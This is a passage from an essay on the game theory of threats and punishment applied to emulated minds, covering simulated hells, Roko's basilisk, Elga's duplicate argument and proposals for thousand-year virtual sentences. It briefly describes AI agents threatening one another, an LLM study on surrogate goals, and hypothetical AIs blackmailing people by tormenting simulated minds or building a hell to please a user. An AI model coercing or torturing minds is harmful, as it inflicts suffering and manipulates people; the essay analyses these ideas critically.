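Here b is a bookkeeper's gain from refusing if she goes unpunished, divided by the sum of that gain and her net loss if the employer punishes her. If the gain and the loss are equal, b is one half, and with p at 10%, the first 97 bookkeepers obey and the 98th refuses. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 990, b is 0.01, and all 100 obey at the same p.

This condition doesn't depend on the cost of punishing, as long as one worker's obedience is worth more to the employer than one punishment costs. Making the punishment more severe strengthens the threat much more than reducing the cost of punishing does. The cost still matters indirectly, because an employer counts as enjoying punishment only if the satisfaction exceeds the cost, so p should rise as the cost falls.

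*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) gives the best formal support for the idea that threats are more believable when punishment costs less. In its version of the game, hints about the threatener's true character keep arriving from outside, for example from former managers talking to journalists. The hints gradually expose an employer that dislikes punishing people, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. Dilmé and Kolb show that over a long series of encounters, such an employer can still deter everyone at the start, but only if punishing costs less than a certain threshold. That threshold is lower than δg/(1 − δ), and it stays finite even if the employer cares about the future as much as the present. So patience can't always make up for a high cost once outsiders can learn about the threatener.

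If the encounters never end, there is no last bookkeeper to start the unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts show that credible threats are then easy to construct, but so are many other outcomes, including some that the employer would not like. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, worked out how punishments can support each other in endless games. Any deviation by a player, however small, brings the same punishment, which is the worst that the others have reason to carry out. If the player tries to escape it partway through, it starts again.

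The employer is also a player in such a game. If it left a refusal unpunished, its workers could ignore its threats from then on, and it would lose g in every later period. Abreu's punishments can be the same for small and large offences, which doesn't matter in his equilibria because nobody ever deviates. It would matter in a firm where some people offended anyway, and there Stigler's case for marginal deterrence would apply.

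### Her grounds for expecting to be safe

A threat also needs an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a guard who says "One more step and I shoot." This stops an intruder only if he believes the guard won't shoot someone who stands still.

The condition for complying has the same form as the earlier one for working hard, where honest workers also risked punishment. If the employer punishes refusal with probability q and compliance with probability s, the punishment does her H units of harm, and complying costs her k, she should comply only if

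(q − s) × H > k.

In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) makes the same point about countries, arguing that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to q − s. If she loses k = 10 by complying and the threatened harm is 20, the gap between the two probabilities must exceed 0.5 for her to gain by complying. If the harm is 1,000, a gap of just over 0.01 is enough. The table shows how much expected harm she avoids by complying when k is 10.

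| Punishment if she refuses (q) | Punishment if she complies (s) | Harm of 20 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16, so she complies | 800, so she complies |
| 100% | 60% | 8, so she refuses | 400, so she complies |
| 100% | 99.5% | 0.1, so she refuses | 5, so she refuses |

Severe punishment can make up for a very poor assurance. In the second row, a bookkeeper threatened with 1,000 units of harm gives in even though she still expects 600 on average afterwards. An employer could therefore keep its workers obedient while treating the obedient ones terribly.

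Free punishment can raise s as well as q, and malice is one reason. Suppose an owner would enjoy hurting the bookkeeper as much as receiving $30. If punishing her costs $100, carrying out a threat leaves the owner $70 worse off. She might doubt the threat, but she can trust the owner to leave her alone if she obeys. If punishing her costs $1, the owner comes out $29 ahead by doing it whether or not she obeys, so she can believe the threat but can no longer assume that obeying will protect her. If her trust is worth $10 a period to the owner, sparing her when she obeys is worthwhile only if δ is at least 29/39, or about 0.74.

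Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that coercion works only when the victim's pain gives the threatener little satisfaction compared with what the victim can do for him. Similarly, Myerson finds that weak countries have more trouble convincing others that they will fight, while powerful countries have more trouble convincing others that they will hold back. Like a very powerful country, a controller with cheap hardware would have trouble convincing emulated minds that it will hold back.

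Mistaken punishments also become more likely when punishment is cheap. An employer that pays $24,000 for each punishment has good reason to check that the bookkeeper refused. If a check costs $50 and a punishment costs $24, an employer that doesn't care about her suffering will save money by skipping the check.

The employer may also make new demands later. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop people from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make them do something. A bookkeeper ordered never to open the safe can see every day that obeying keeps her out of trouble. If her employer wants a password instead, she has to hand it over before she can find out whether the employer will want another. Schelling thought a long record of keeping promises to make no further demands might be the only way to prove such promises in advance. According to the Belfer Center, the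 political scientist Reid Pauly studied assurances given to countries with nuclear weapons programmes because he expected those to be the hardest cases.

Suppose that she loses 10 each time she gives in, and that giving in brings a 90% chance of the same demand again. If she always gives in, she loses 100 on average, instead of the 10 she would lose from a single demand. If refusing once would end the demands, she should accept a punishment of 20, although she would still give in to avoid one of 1,000. The employer has more reason to keep making demands when punishing her costs it little. If she refuses one demand in five and the employer gains 10 from each success, a demand brings in 8 on average. Punishing the refusals costs an average of 20 per demand when c is 100, but only 0.2 when c is 1.

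Compellence does favour a controller with cheap hardware in one way. Schelling says that the punishment often has to start first and continue until the victim gives in, so the threatener has to be able to keep it up. An employer could put the bookkeeper in the cell and leave her there until she agreed, so she wouldn't need to wonder whether the employer was bluffing. If she experienced a year every minute, though, software would have to watch for her answer, because a manager would react too slowly.

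Backups can also make a threat to kill more believable. Schelling describes a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is hidden. The captain's mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them. A controller could kill one emulation and ask its backup the same question.

### Proof that a punishment happened

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show it means a threat. It can spend something it won't get back, or it can arrange to be worse off later if it backs down. Spending works as a signal when a bluffer would not be willing to spend as much. Slantchev emphasizes in *Military Threats* that military moves are inherently costly, which makes armies useful for this kind of signal.

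Suppose being feared is worth $50,000 to an employer that would punish refusals, and $20,000 to one that is bluffing. To prove it is serious, an employer could punish one worker for a year in front of the others, which at the lowest estimate would cost about $24,000 at 2026 prices. Only the serious employer would pay that much, so the demonstration would be convincing. If the punishment cost $24, both would do it, and the workers would learn only that their employer had the equipment. Similarly, in Kreps and Wilson's model, when both kinds of threatener would fight, seeing a fight gives nobody a reason to change their mind about which kind they face.

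Even if the computing were free, torturing a worker would still hurt the employer by showing that it had few scruples. The bookkeeper would then have more reason to believe the threat and less reason to believe the assurance.

The demonstration might also be fake, since ordinary software could produce a video of the bookkeeper screaming without running a mind. Or a controller could carry out the real punishment and hide it, because a machine running suffering people looks the same from outside as one doing payroll. Schelling noted that staking one's reputation on a threat requires publicity and doesn't work if others cannot observe the outcome.

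An electricity meter could show that a machine had done enough work to simulate a year of life, but not whether that year was painful, because a year of pain uses about as much electricity as a year of bookkeeping. A worker who returned with a year of memories would be better evidence, since her colleagues could question her for hours and look for contradictions. If Hanson is right that editing memories would be mostly impossible, the employer could hardly have given her those memories without running her for a subjective year. But it might have given her a comfortable year and ordered her to lie about it.

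The employer could instead publish her saved state and a record of every input she received. Anyone with enough hardware could then repeat the calculation and check that it ended in the same state, but this would put her through the punishment again. Cryptographers can prove that a computer carried out a calculation without anyone having to repeat it, but the proof usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself. If it multiplied the cost by a thousand, a $24 punishment would cost $24,000 again, and only a serious employer would pay for it.

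Proving that a punishment did not happen would be even harder. An employer could let inspectors examine one machine, but it couldn't show them that no other machine was running the bookkeeper. Outsiders may therefore find it easier to confirm a threat than an assurance that no punishment took place.

### Refusing every threat

The bookkeeper could respond by making it known that she never gives in. Schelling considered obstinacy and plain disbelief good defences, especially if genuine, but only if the threatener learned of them before committing to the threat, because being stubborn afterwards just gets the victim punished.

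Whether such a policy discourages threats depends on how much they cost the employer. Suppose each success is worth 10, the employer punishes every refusal, and she gives in with probability y. Threatening her is profitable if

10 × y > c × (1 − y).

If c is 100, threats are profitable only when y is above 0.91, so she can make them unprofitable by refusing one in ten. If c is 1, threats are profitable whenever y is above 0.09, so she has to refuse more than ten out of every 11. If punishing her is free, any chance of success makes a threat worthwhile, and the employer loses nothing by trying even if she never gives in. Occasional resistance then no longer protects anyone, which may be the most important effect of cheap punishment on threats.

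She also has to consider how much harm the policy would expose her to. Suppose a bookkeeper who always gives in faces ten threats a year and loses 10 each time, for a total of 100. One who never gives in will face fewer threats, but some people will threaten her anyway out of malice or ignorance, and she will suffer the full punishment each time. If each punishment is a loss of 20, never giving in is better as long as she faces fewer than five threats a year. If the loss is 1,000, it is better only if she faces less than one every ten years. The policy makes sense against severe punishment only if it stops nearly all threats, which is less likely when the punishment is easy to carry out.

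People usually have trouble proving that they would never give in to a threat. An emulation might find it easier, because her employer could threaten a copy of her first and see whether the copy gave in. But the same method would expose any weakness. If each new approach had a 5% chance of working, an employer that reloaded her after every refusal would have a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts.

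In Kreps and Wilson's second model, both sides can build a reputation. They may then fight for a long time, each hoping the other will give up first, even if both are almost certain to lose by fighting in the short run. In such a contest between an employer and an emulation, each round might cost the employer a few dollars and put the emulation through a year of misery. She would need some other advantage to outlast the employer, such as skills the employer couldn't find elsewhere.

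Being unable to comply with a threat is often a better defence than being unwilling. Schelling mentions that Yale instructors had no power to change a grade once it was on record, which protected them from students' threats. If the bookkeeper's software prevented her from altering old entries, threatening her would not get them altered, however little it took to punish her. This would protect her from anyone who wanted the books changed, but not from someone who only wanted to hurt her.

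### Threats between artificial agents

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to threaten each other on behalf of the people or organizations they represent. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme for avoiding destructive conflicts between such systems. It treats credibility as a central problem, both for commitments to carry out threats and for commitments not to give in to them.

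In 2017, Tobias Baumann described a proposal to give an agent a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent does what she wants. Bob could instruct the agent in advance to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same amount, and the threat is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

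This is an example of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents play a game that leaves nobody worse off. A policy of never yielding is not a safe Pareto improvement, because it takes away something Alice could have gained, so she has more reason to resist it than a surrogate goal. She must still believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and in the basic version she could threaten the advertisements anyway. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would hurt him if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

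Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Simply explaining the policy in a prompt worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary equivalent, and answers the translation without seeing the original.

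The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might behave quite differently.

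A surrogate goal would be harder for the bookkeeper to adopt. She would have to fear something harmless, such as her employer running a meaningless calculation for a minute, as much as she feared a year of pain. People can't choose their fears like that, and neither could a faithful emulation. She could let a software agent with a surrogate goal make some of her decisions, such as whether to release her savings. But an employer who wanted her to do the accounts would still have to threaten her directly, and an owner who enjoyed hurting her would not accept a meaningless calculation instead.

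## Simulated hells and threats to punish copies

So far the employer has threatened to punish the bookkeeper herself. A controller could also torment other emulations and publicize it, so that people it had never dealt with would fear the same treatment. Or it could threaten to torture a copy of someone it couldn't reach.

### The case for a hell as a deterrent

A simulated hell is meant to frighten people outside it, so it only works if they know about it. Prisons frighten people too, but a secret prison would still keep its inmates from hurting anyone else. An owner who torments stolen emulations for pleasure doesn't need others to know and has good reason to hide it. A dictator might combine all three purposes by locking up rivals, enjoying their pain and broadcasting it.

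The argument for keeping a hell as a deterrent goes roughly like this:

1. Some acts, such as releasing an engineered plague, are so harmful that preventing even one would be worth a great deal.
2. Some people would risk prison or death to commit them.
3. Some of those people would hold back if they expected centuries of agony instead.
4. They would expect that only if a hell existed and had people in it.
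5. The inmates would suffer less than the victims of the prevented acts would have.

Few people would dispute that such acts and such attackers exist, but it is less clear that the threat of a simulated hell would stop them. Research on ordinary crime suggests that harsher punishment does little to deter people who don't expect to get caught. A biological attacker could also escape the punishment by blowing himself up, which would leave no brain to scan.

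The suffering inside would also add up quickly. A hell that held 100 people for 1,000 subjective years each would contain 100,000 years of agony. If it prevented one attack that would have killed 1,000 people, each with 40 years left to live, it would save 40,000 years of life. The hell would then do more harm than good even if a year of agony were no worse than losing a year of life.

### Bentham and the empty hell

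The weakest premise is that a simulated hell needs real inmates to deter people. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in *The Rationale of Punishment* that punishment is like an investment, in which the state inflicts suffering in the hope of preventing crime. He separated a punishment's real value, which is how bad it would seem to someone who knew exactly what it involved, from its apparent value, which is how bad it seems to a person tempted to offend. Only the apparent punishment can influence that person, while the real punishment causes the suffering. Bentham thought any suffering beyond what is needed to keep up the appearance, reform offenders or compensate victims is "just so much misery run to waste". He thought it would be folly or cruelty to hang a man if hanging him in effigy frightened people just as much.

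By this reasoning, a hell that everyone believed in would prevent just as much crime if it were empty. Emulations make this deception easy, because a controller could announce that an offender had gone to hell and then simply pause her. People outside would see neither a paused emulation nor a tortured one, and keeping her paused requires only storage. Bentham's exceptions don't justify a real hell, since nobody comes out of it reformed and the suffering doesn't compensate victims.

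A controller might still need to inflict actual suffering if people found out that the hell was empty. Suppose 20 people know this and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that nobody has talked after ten years is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Leaks from a real hell would only make people more afraid. But a controller could reduce the number of people who knew by having emulated staff do the work and, at the end of each day, deleting them or restoring them from an earlier backup.

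Whether people believe in a simulated hell also depends on the reputation of whoever runs it. A government known for cruelty could leave its hell empty and most people would still believe that copies were being tortured there, especially if real torture were so easy that faking it seemed pointless. A humane government would be more likely to want an empty hell, but it would have more trouble making people afraid of it, because they would suspect that it was empty.

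A sceptical public might insist on repeating the calculation to check that a suffering mind was really running, and a fake would fail this check. Even then, one victim might be enough, because people could go on fearing a single verified day of torture for decades. Torturing a second person would add little to their fear.

The controller could also fill its hell with programs that scream but feel nothing. When discussing entertainment, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that non-conscious systems that mimic suffering could be acceptable substitutes for minds that suffer. They add that someone might still object to the appearance of deliberate cruelty on grounds of dignity or symbolism. But it would be hard to know that the programs felt nothing, and harder the more closely they imitated a suffering person.

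An empty simulated hell would be dangerous even if it deterred people, because a later ruler who inherited the machines and thought people were no longer frightened enough could immediately start running emulated convicts in it.

### Whether belief in hell improves conduct

Bentham had no data on how much crime any punishment prevented. Religion provides a rough test of his idea, because many people already believe in a hell that nobody can inspect.

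Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared crime in 67 countries with surveys of 143,197 people. Belief in hell predicted less crime, and belief in heaven predicted more. When both beliefs were in the same statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in belief in hell was associated with a fall of almost two standard deviations in crime, and belief in heaven with a rise of about the same size. Both associations remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, inequality, imprisonment and several other national differences.

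Effects that large are a warning sign. If ρ is the correlation between the two beliefs across countries, the two coefficients imply that together the beliefs explain a share of the variation in crime equal to about

7.6 × (1 − ρ).

This share can't be more than one, so ρ must be at least 0.87. Countries where belief in heaven is common are mostly countries where belief in hell is common too. It also follows that the simple correlation between belief in hell and crime is no stronger than about −0.24. The dramatic result comes from comparing countries with the same level of belief in heaven but different levels of belief in hell, and the data contain few large differences of that kind.

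Rees (2012), in *Does belief in a compassionate god increase murder rates?*, also notes that looking only at the gap between belief in heaven and belief in hell treats a country where the figures are 95% and 50% the same as one where they are 50% and 5%. The crime data also put Sweden and Norway level with South Africa, which probably reflects how countries record crime more than how much they have. Murder is easier to count, and the sociologist Gary Jensen had found more of it in countries where many people believed in both God and the Devil.

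Even a reliable pattern among countries might not hold among individuals. Richer countries tend to be less religious, but rich Americans go to church about as often as poor ones, as Gelman (2012) notes in *Belief in hell is associated with lower crime rates*. *Let's get rid of heaven, hell is what we need* (Practical Ethics, 2012) similarly warns against concluding that any particular person obeys the law because he believes in hell.

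Experiments avoid some of these problems. In one that Shariff and Rhemtulla describe, Christians spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing person, or something neutral. They then paid themselves for solving anagrams, apparently without anyone checking. Those who had written about a forgiving God overpaid themselves by nearly two dollars on average, and every other group by less than 50 cents. Writing about a punishing God didn't reduce theft compared with the neutral topic, but the neutral group stole so little that there was hardly any theft to reduce. The experiment is therefore some evidence that expecting forgiveness encourages theft, but almost none about whether fear of hell prevents it.

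Research outside the laboratory has involved a wider range of people. For *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues had about a thousand people play games in up to 15 communities, from Fiji to Tanzania. In one game, each player had 30 coins and two cups, one for the player and one for a distant stranger of the same religion. Before each roll of a two-coloured die, the player silently chose a cup. If the die showed one colour, the player was supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup, and if it showed the other, in the other cup. Nobody could detect cheating on a single roll, but a player who ended up with far more than 15 coins had probably cheated.

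An earlier analysis of the same project found that people who saw their god as punishing and watchful were slightly but consistently fairer to the stranger. Bendixen and colleagues tested whether believing that the god was angered by immoral behaviour also mattered, and found no reliable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of punishment explains the fairness, since a threat should work best against the acts it covers. In another study, reminding the Ik people of Uganda about supernatural punishment made them more generous to a needy neighbour, but a study in several cultures found no clear link between such beliefs and charitable giving.

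The threat of hell would probably work less well for a controller than it does for a religion. Believers usually think that God sees everything, so they expect certain detection as well as severe punishment. The bookkeeper knows that her employer checks only one ledger in a thousand, so she has less reason to fear being caught.

The threat of a simulated hell might also make millions of law-abiding people a little less happy, even if the hell stayed empty. Shariff and Aknin (2014), in *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, found that people who believe in hell are less happy and less satisfied with their lives, and an experiment suggested that thinking about hell was partly responsible.

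### Three reasons to fear for a copy

Suppose a thief steals a saved state of the bookkeeper while she goes on working on her employer's machines. The thief can't hurt her but can run a copy and threaten to torture it unless she sends money. She might pay because she cares about the copy, because she expects to become it, or because she suspects she already is it.

Caring about a copy is like caring about a sister. If the copy would suffer H units of harm, paying costs the bookkeeper k, and she gives the copy's suffering a weight of w compared with her own, she should pay when

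w × H > k,

provided that she believes both the threat and the assurance. With H at 1,000 and k at 10, a weight just over 0.01 is enough. A completely selfish person has a weight of zero and can ignore this kind of threat.

Whether she can expect to become the copy depends on when the copying happens. If her employer plans to copy her tonight and torture one of the two, both will remember going to bed afraid, and she may reasonably dread waking up as the one who is tortured. But the thief's copy comes from a state saved last week, so it has no memory of this week, and nothing that happens to her from now on could turn her into it.

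A selfish bookkeeper could still worry that she was the copy if the thief had made it from her current state and put it in a replica of her office, because both she and the copy would remember arriving at work.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga used this kind of doubt to threaten a completely selfish character. Dr. Evil is safe in a moon base and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If the duplicate does what would amount to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise, it will torture him.

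In Adam Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004), Dr. Evil learns that someone has created a duplicate of him whose experiences match his own, and that the duplicate will be tortured unless it acts as if surrendering. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil.

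To show this, Elga imagines a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- The probability of heads is 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10%.
- If he learned that either he was Al and the coin had landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it had landed tails, it would still be 10%.

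The claim about learning that he is Al makes "Al and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The last claim makes "duplicate and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads" too, so the two tails possibilities are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each of them has 45%. "Al and heads" therefore has 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

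The last claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by changing the story so that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Al goes to sleep thinking that the coin will probably land tails. Whoever wakes up has learned nothing new about the coin, Elga says, so he should still think it probably landed tails. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would be certain of heads however the coin had landed.

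Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, denies that the person who wakes up has to keep the probability of heads at 10%. He compares this person to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on two only if horse two won. She had good reason to give each number a one-in-six chance before, but now she is as ignorant about the die as about the horses. Similarly, whoever wakes up learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al, and he may have no idea how likely that is.

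Weatherson thinks the mistake is to treat ignorance as a known risk, like the spin of a fair roulette wheel. Al can treat the two possibilities equally by giving both the same range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, instead of 50% each. Weatherson also describes a woman with infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. Elga's principle gives each number zero probability of being hers, although she certainly has one of them.

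These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 50%, but weaker reasons to think Dr. Evil can safely refuse. If torture is a loss of 1,000 and surrender is a loss of 10, surrendering is better for him whenever his chance of being the duplicate is above 1%. A range of 20% to 80% is entirely above that. He can reasonably refuse only if his range extends almost to zero, which Weatherson allows.

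Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion for a different reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his base, with experiences identical to his, and arranging to torture them if they surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so surrendering would be the dangerous choice. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions. If two controllers did this with emulations, the one who could afford more hardware would win.

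Unlike Dr. Evil, the bookkeeper has no guarantee that the thief is telling the truth. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has made n copies in her exact state. If receiving the message doesn't change that 10%, her chance of being a copy is

0.1 × n / (n + 1),

which is 5% for one copy and never reaches 10%. At the stakes above, even 5% is a good reason to pay. The thief may not need to make any copies at all, so Bentham's point about empty hells applies here too.

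### Roko's basilisk

A threat can also target people who will die before the threatener exists. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an example on LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its usual form, the argument concerns a future superintelligent AI whose goal is to do as much good as possible. The earlier it exists, the more lives it can save, so it has a reason to want people in the past to have worked hard on building it. It could give them an incentive by punishing those who knew that someone might build it and didn't help, or simulations of them if they had died by then.

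The threat can't influence people who have never heard of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. Readers therefore named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made the argument famous. He later said that he hadn't thought the argument worked, but that nobody should publish something they believed would get its readers tortured.

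Once the AI exists, punishing anyone would change nothing, because people in 2010 either helped or didn't, and torturing simulations of them cannot make it exist any sooner. What Bentham would call the apparent punishment was entirely in the minds of people reading the post, and real punishment decades later adds nothing to it.

Defenders reply that the AI would be following a policy of punishment, and that such a policy can be worth having even if each punishment comes too late to change what people did. They often compare this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. The money is already in place when the person chooses, but people who take only the closed box end up with much more. Similarly,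 if people in the past could predict whether the AI would punish them, an AI with a policy of punishing would get more help.

Let d be how much more likely someone is to help if the AI really would punish than if it wouldn't. If the help is worth G, a fraction y of people help, and punishing each of the others costs c, the policy pays only when

d × G > (1 − y) × c.

A perfect predictor could make d large, but someone reading a forum in 2010 can't examine an AI that nobody has designed. They will be just as frightened or unimpressed whether or not it would carry out the threat, so d is close to zero, and so is the benefit of the policy. Cheap computing lowers c, but an AI that wanted to do good would have to count the victims' suffering as part of c.

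Most people who have thought about the argument reject it for several other reasons too. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping to build it, so fear of punishment isn't a clear reason either to help or to refuse. (Critics of Pascal's wager make the same objection about gods who reward different religions.) The AI also gains nothing by threatening a reader who ignores all such threats. Finally, its builders can choose not to build an AI that tortures anybody.

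The simulations are another weak point, because hardly anyone who read the post will leave a scanned brain behind. A simulation built from a reader's emails and forum posts would be like the language model trained on a diary, and the reader would have little reason to expect to wake up as it.

Elga's principle applies only to someone who is confident that his world contains a duplicate in his state. Dr. Evil had reason to be confident, because the message he received came from people who never lie. A frightened reader who thinks he could already be in the simulation, facing the test now, is in a similar situation, but his only evidence is a forum post. Elga calls it absurd to give the same weight to every imaginable world in which one is deceived.

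### Blackmail, revenge and fanaticism

Nick Bostrom used the term *mind crime* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for harm that an AI does to conscious minds inside its own computations. For example, an AI might commit blackmail by threatening to mistreat simulated minds unless people outside meet its demands. He also suggested that an AI might create simulations to make observers unsure whether they themselves were simulated, as the Philosophy Defense Force does to Dr. Evil.

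Blackmail with simulated strangers would work best on kind people. At the lowest estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, a blackmailer could threaten a thousand hours of agony that would cost $2,740 to simulate, without kidnapping anyone. The target would have trouble checking whether the victims were conscious or even existed. A blackmailer who only wanted money would have no reason to torture anyone after a refusal, unless carrying out the threat would make other targets more likely to pay.

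Someone who wants revenge has a reason to carry out the punishment rather than fake it. Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would not be satisfied with a simulated hell that has nobody in it or a prisoner whose emulation is paused. To them, the punishment itself is the benefit, and it would be worth inflicting even if nobody else ever heard about it.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this motive could cause suffering on an enormous scale. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good people and evil ones, and a willingness to use any means. Most people favor punishment partly as retribution, but usually only for a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever. Fanatics may drop both limits. Regimes such as Stalin's and the Khmer Rouge tortured people partly for confessions and control, but often seemed to inflict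 more suffering than those purposes required.

Researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One statement was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever." They counted only people who agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These people made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support was somewhat lower, at 7–11% and 16–23% respectively, for a statement that the respondent would personally create such a system if they could.

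These figures are rough. The researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of respondents, which left an average of about 180 per country, so 11–14% would be only 20 to 25 people in each. The samples were not representative, translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people paid to take online surveys don't always read them carefully. Agreeing with an abstract statement is also very different from running a torture machine. But if the same share of people worldwide agreed and even 1% of them meant it, that would still be millions of people.

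More than half of the respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. At 2026 prices and the lowest estimate of computing needs, simulating all of them for one subjective year would cost about $1.9 trillion, which is too much for nearly any government. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall to $1.9 billion, which a small country could pay.

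The essay considers religious fanatics the greater danger, although its researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would probably consider doing so blasphemous. The researchers suggest that a fanatic might still build one to make scripture come true, or that an AI trying to please its user might build one without being asked. Secular movements could also build hells for traitors or counter-revolutionaries. Support for creating hell was moderately correlated with fanatical attitudes (between 0.26 and 0.37) and with sadism (0.25), so some supporters may just want an excuse for cruelty.

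Fanatics would be poor at using a hell as a deterrent, even if deterrence were one of their aims. People readily believe fanatics' threats, but may not believe that complying will keep them safe from someone who thinks they are evil and deserve to suffer.

A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols and the European colonial powers committed enormous atrocities mainly because they were much stronger than their victims. The reader would rather spread power widely than try to make powerful people less fanatical. One reply was that conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. That reply is probably right about eternal torture, but the objection is stronger for emulations, because a controller has almost complete power over the minds on its hardware. Even one vengeful owner could keep a private hell running without a movement or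 ideology behind it.

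## Thousand-year sentences, the law of cruel punishment and proposed protections

A private owner could secretly run a simulated hell, but a government that wanted to give emulations very long sentences would have to justify the sentences publicly. In a 2013 blog post, Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Oxford, described what such a sentence might look like. The post started an angry argument, and she later said she had never meant to recommend the idea.

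### Roache's thousand-year sentence

The post was about the mother and stepfather who killed four-year-old Daniel Pelka after starving and beating him for months. They had just received life sentences with a minimum of 30 years. In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and asked whether technology could make such sentences more severe without inhumane methods.

She had four suggestions. Doctors could extend prisoners' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries, prisons could make time seem to pass more slowly, and robots could replace human guards, who protect themselves by keeping prisoners reasonably content. The fourth suggestion was to scan the convict's brain and run the emulation a million times faster than normal, so that it served 1,000 years in about eight and a half hours. Rehabilitation could take a few more hours, which the convict would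 experience as several centuries. The convict could therefore complete 1,000 years of hard labour and return reformed within a day.

Roache expected this to be much cheaper than keeping a biological prisoner alive for 1,000 years. At 2026 prices and the lowest estimate of the computing a brain needs, it would cost $24 million, which is about half as much as 1,000 years in an American federal prison but 17 times as much as the 30 years she objected to.

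The proposal rests on the retributivist view that punishment should be proportionate to the crime, whether or not it does any further good. Roache assumed this view without arguing for it, because she considered it mainstream in British law and everywhere else she could think of. Without that view, the thousand years would have little purpose, since the rehabilitation comes after them.

Roache's main doubt was about identity. If the scan destroys the brain and the emulation is a new person, the state has executed the convict and is punishing someone who remembers the crime but did not commit it. Roache opposed the death penalty, so this would be a serious problem for her. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the convict is still in a cell while a copy does the hard labour. She doubted that philosophers would ever settle these questions well enough for anyone to use emulation as a punishment.

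Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that a person can survive by becoming an emulation, and that copies might share responsibility for what an earlier version did, much as people today answer for what they did last year. Punishing the emulation would then be fair, but a judge would still have to decide how much punishment each copy deserves. If a murderer had made ten copies of himself since the crime, sentencing each copy to a thousand years would add up to 10,000 years for one murder.

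### Wallace, Davies and Sandberg

The best objection came from David Wallace, who commented on the post that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist. Britain does not use them, on the principle that the state should not inflict that much suffering on anyone, even on people who inflicted as much themselves. New technology is unnecessary either way, because a punishment doesn't have to match the suffering of the crime if this principle is right, and the existing methods could make it match if the principle is wrong.

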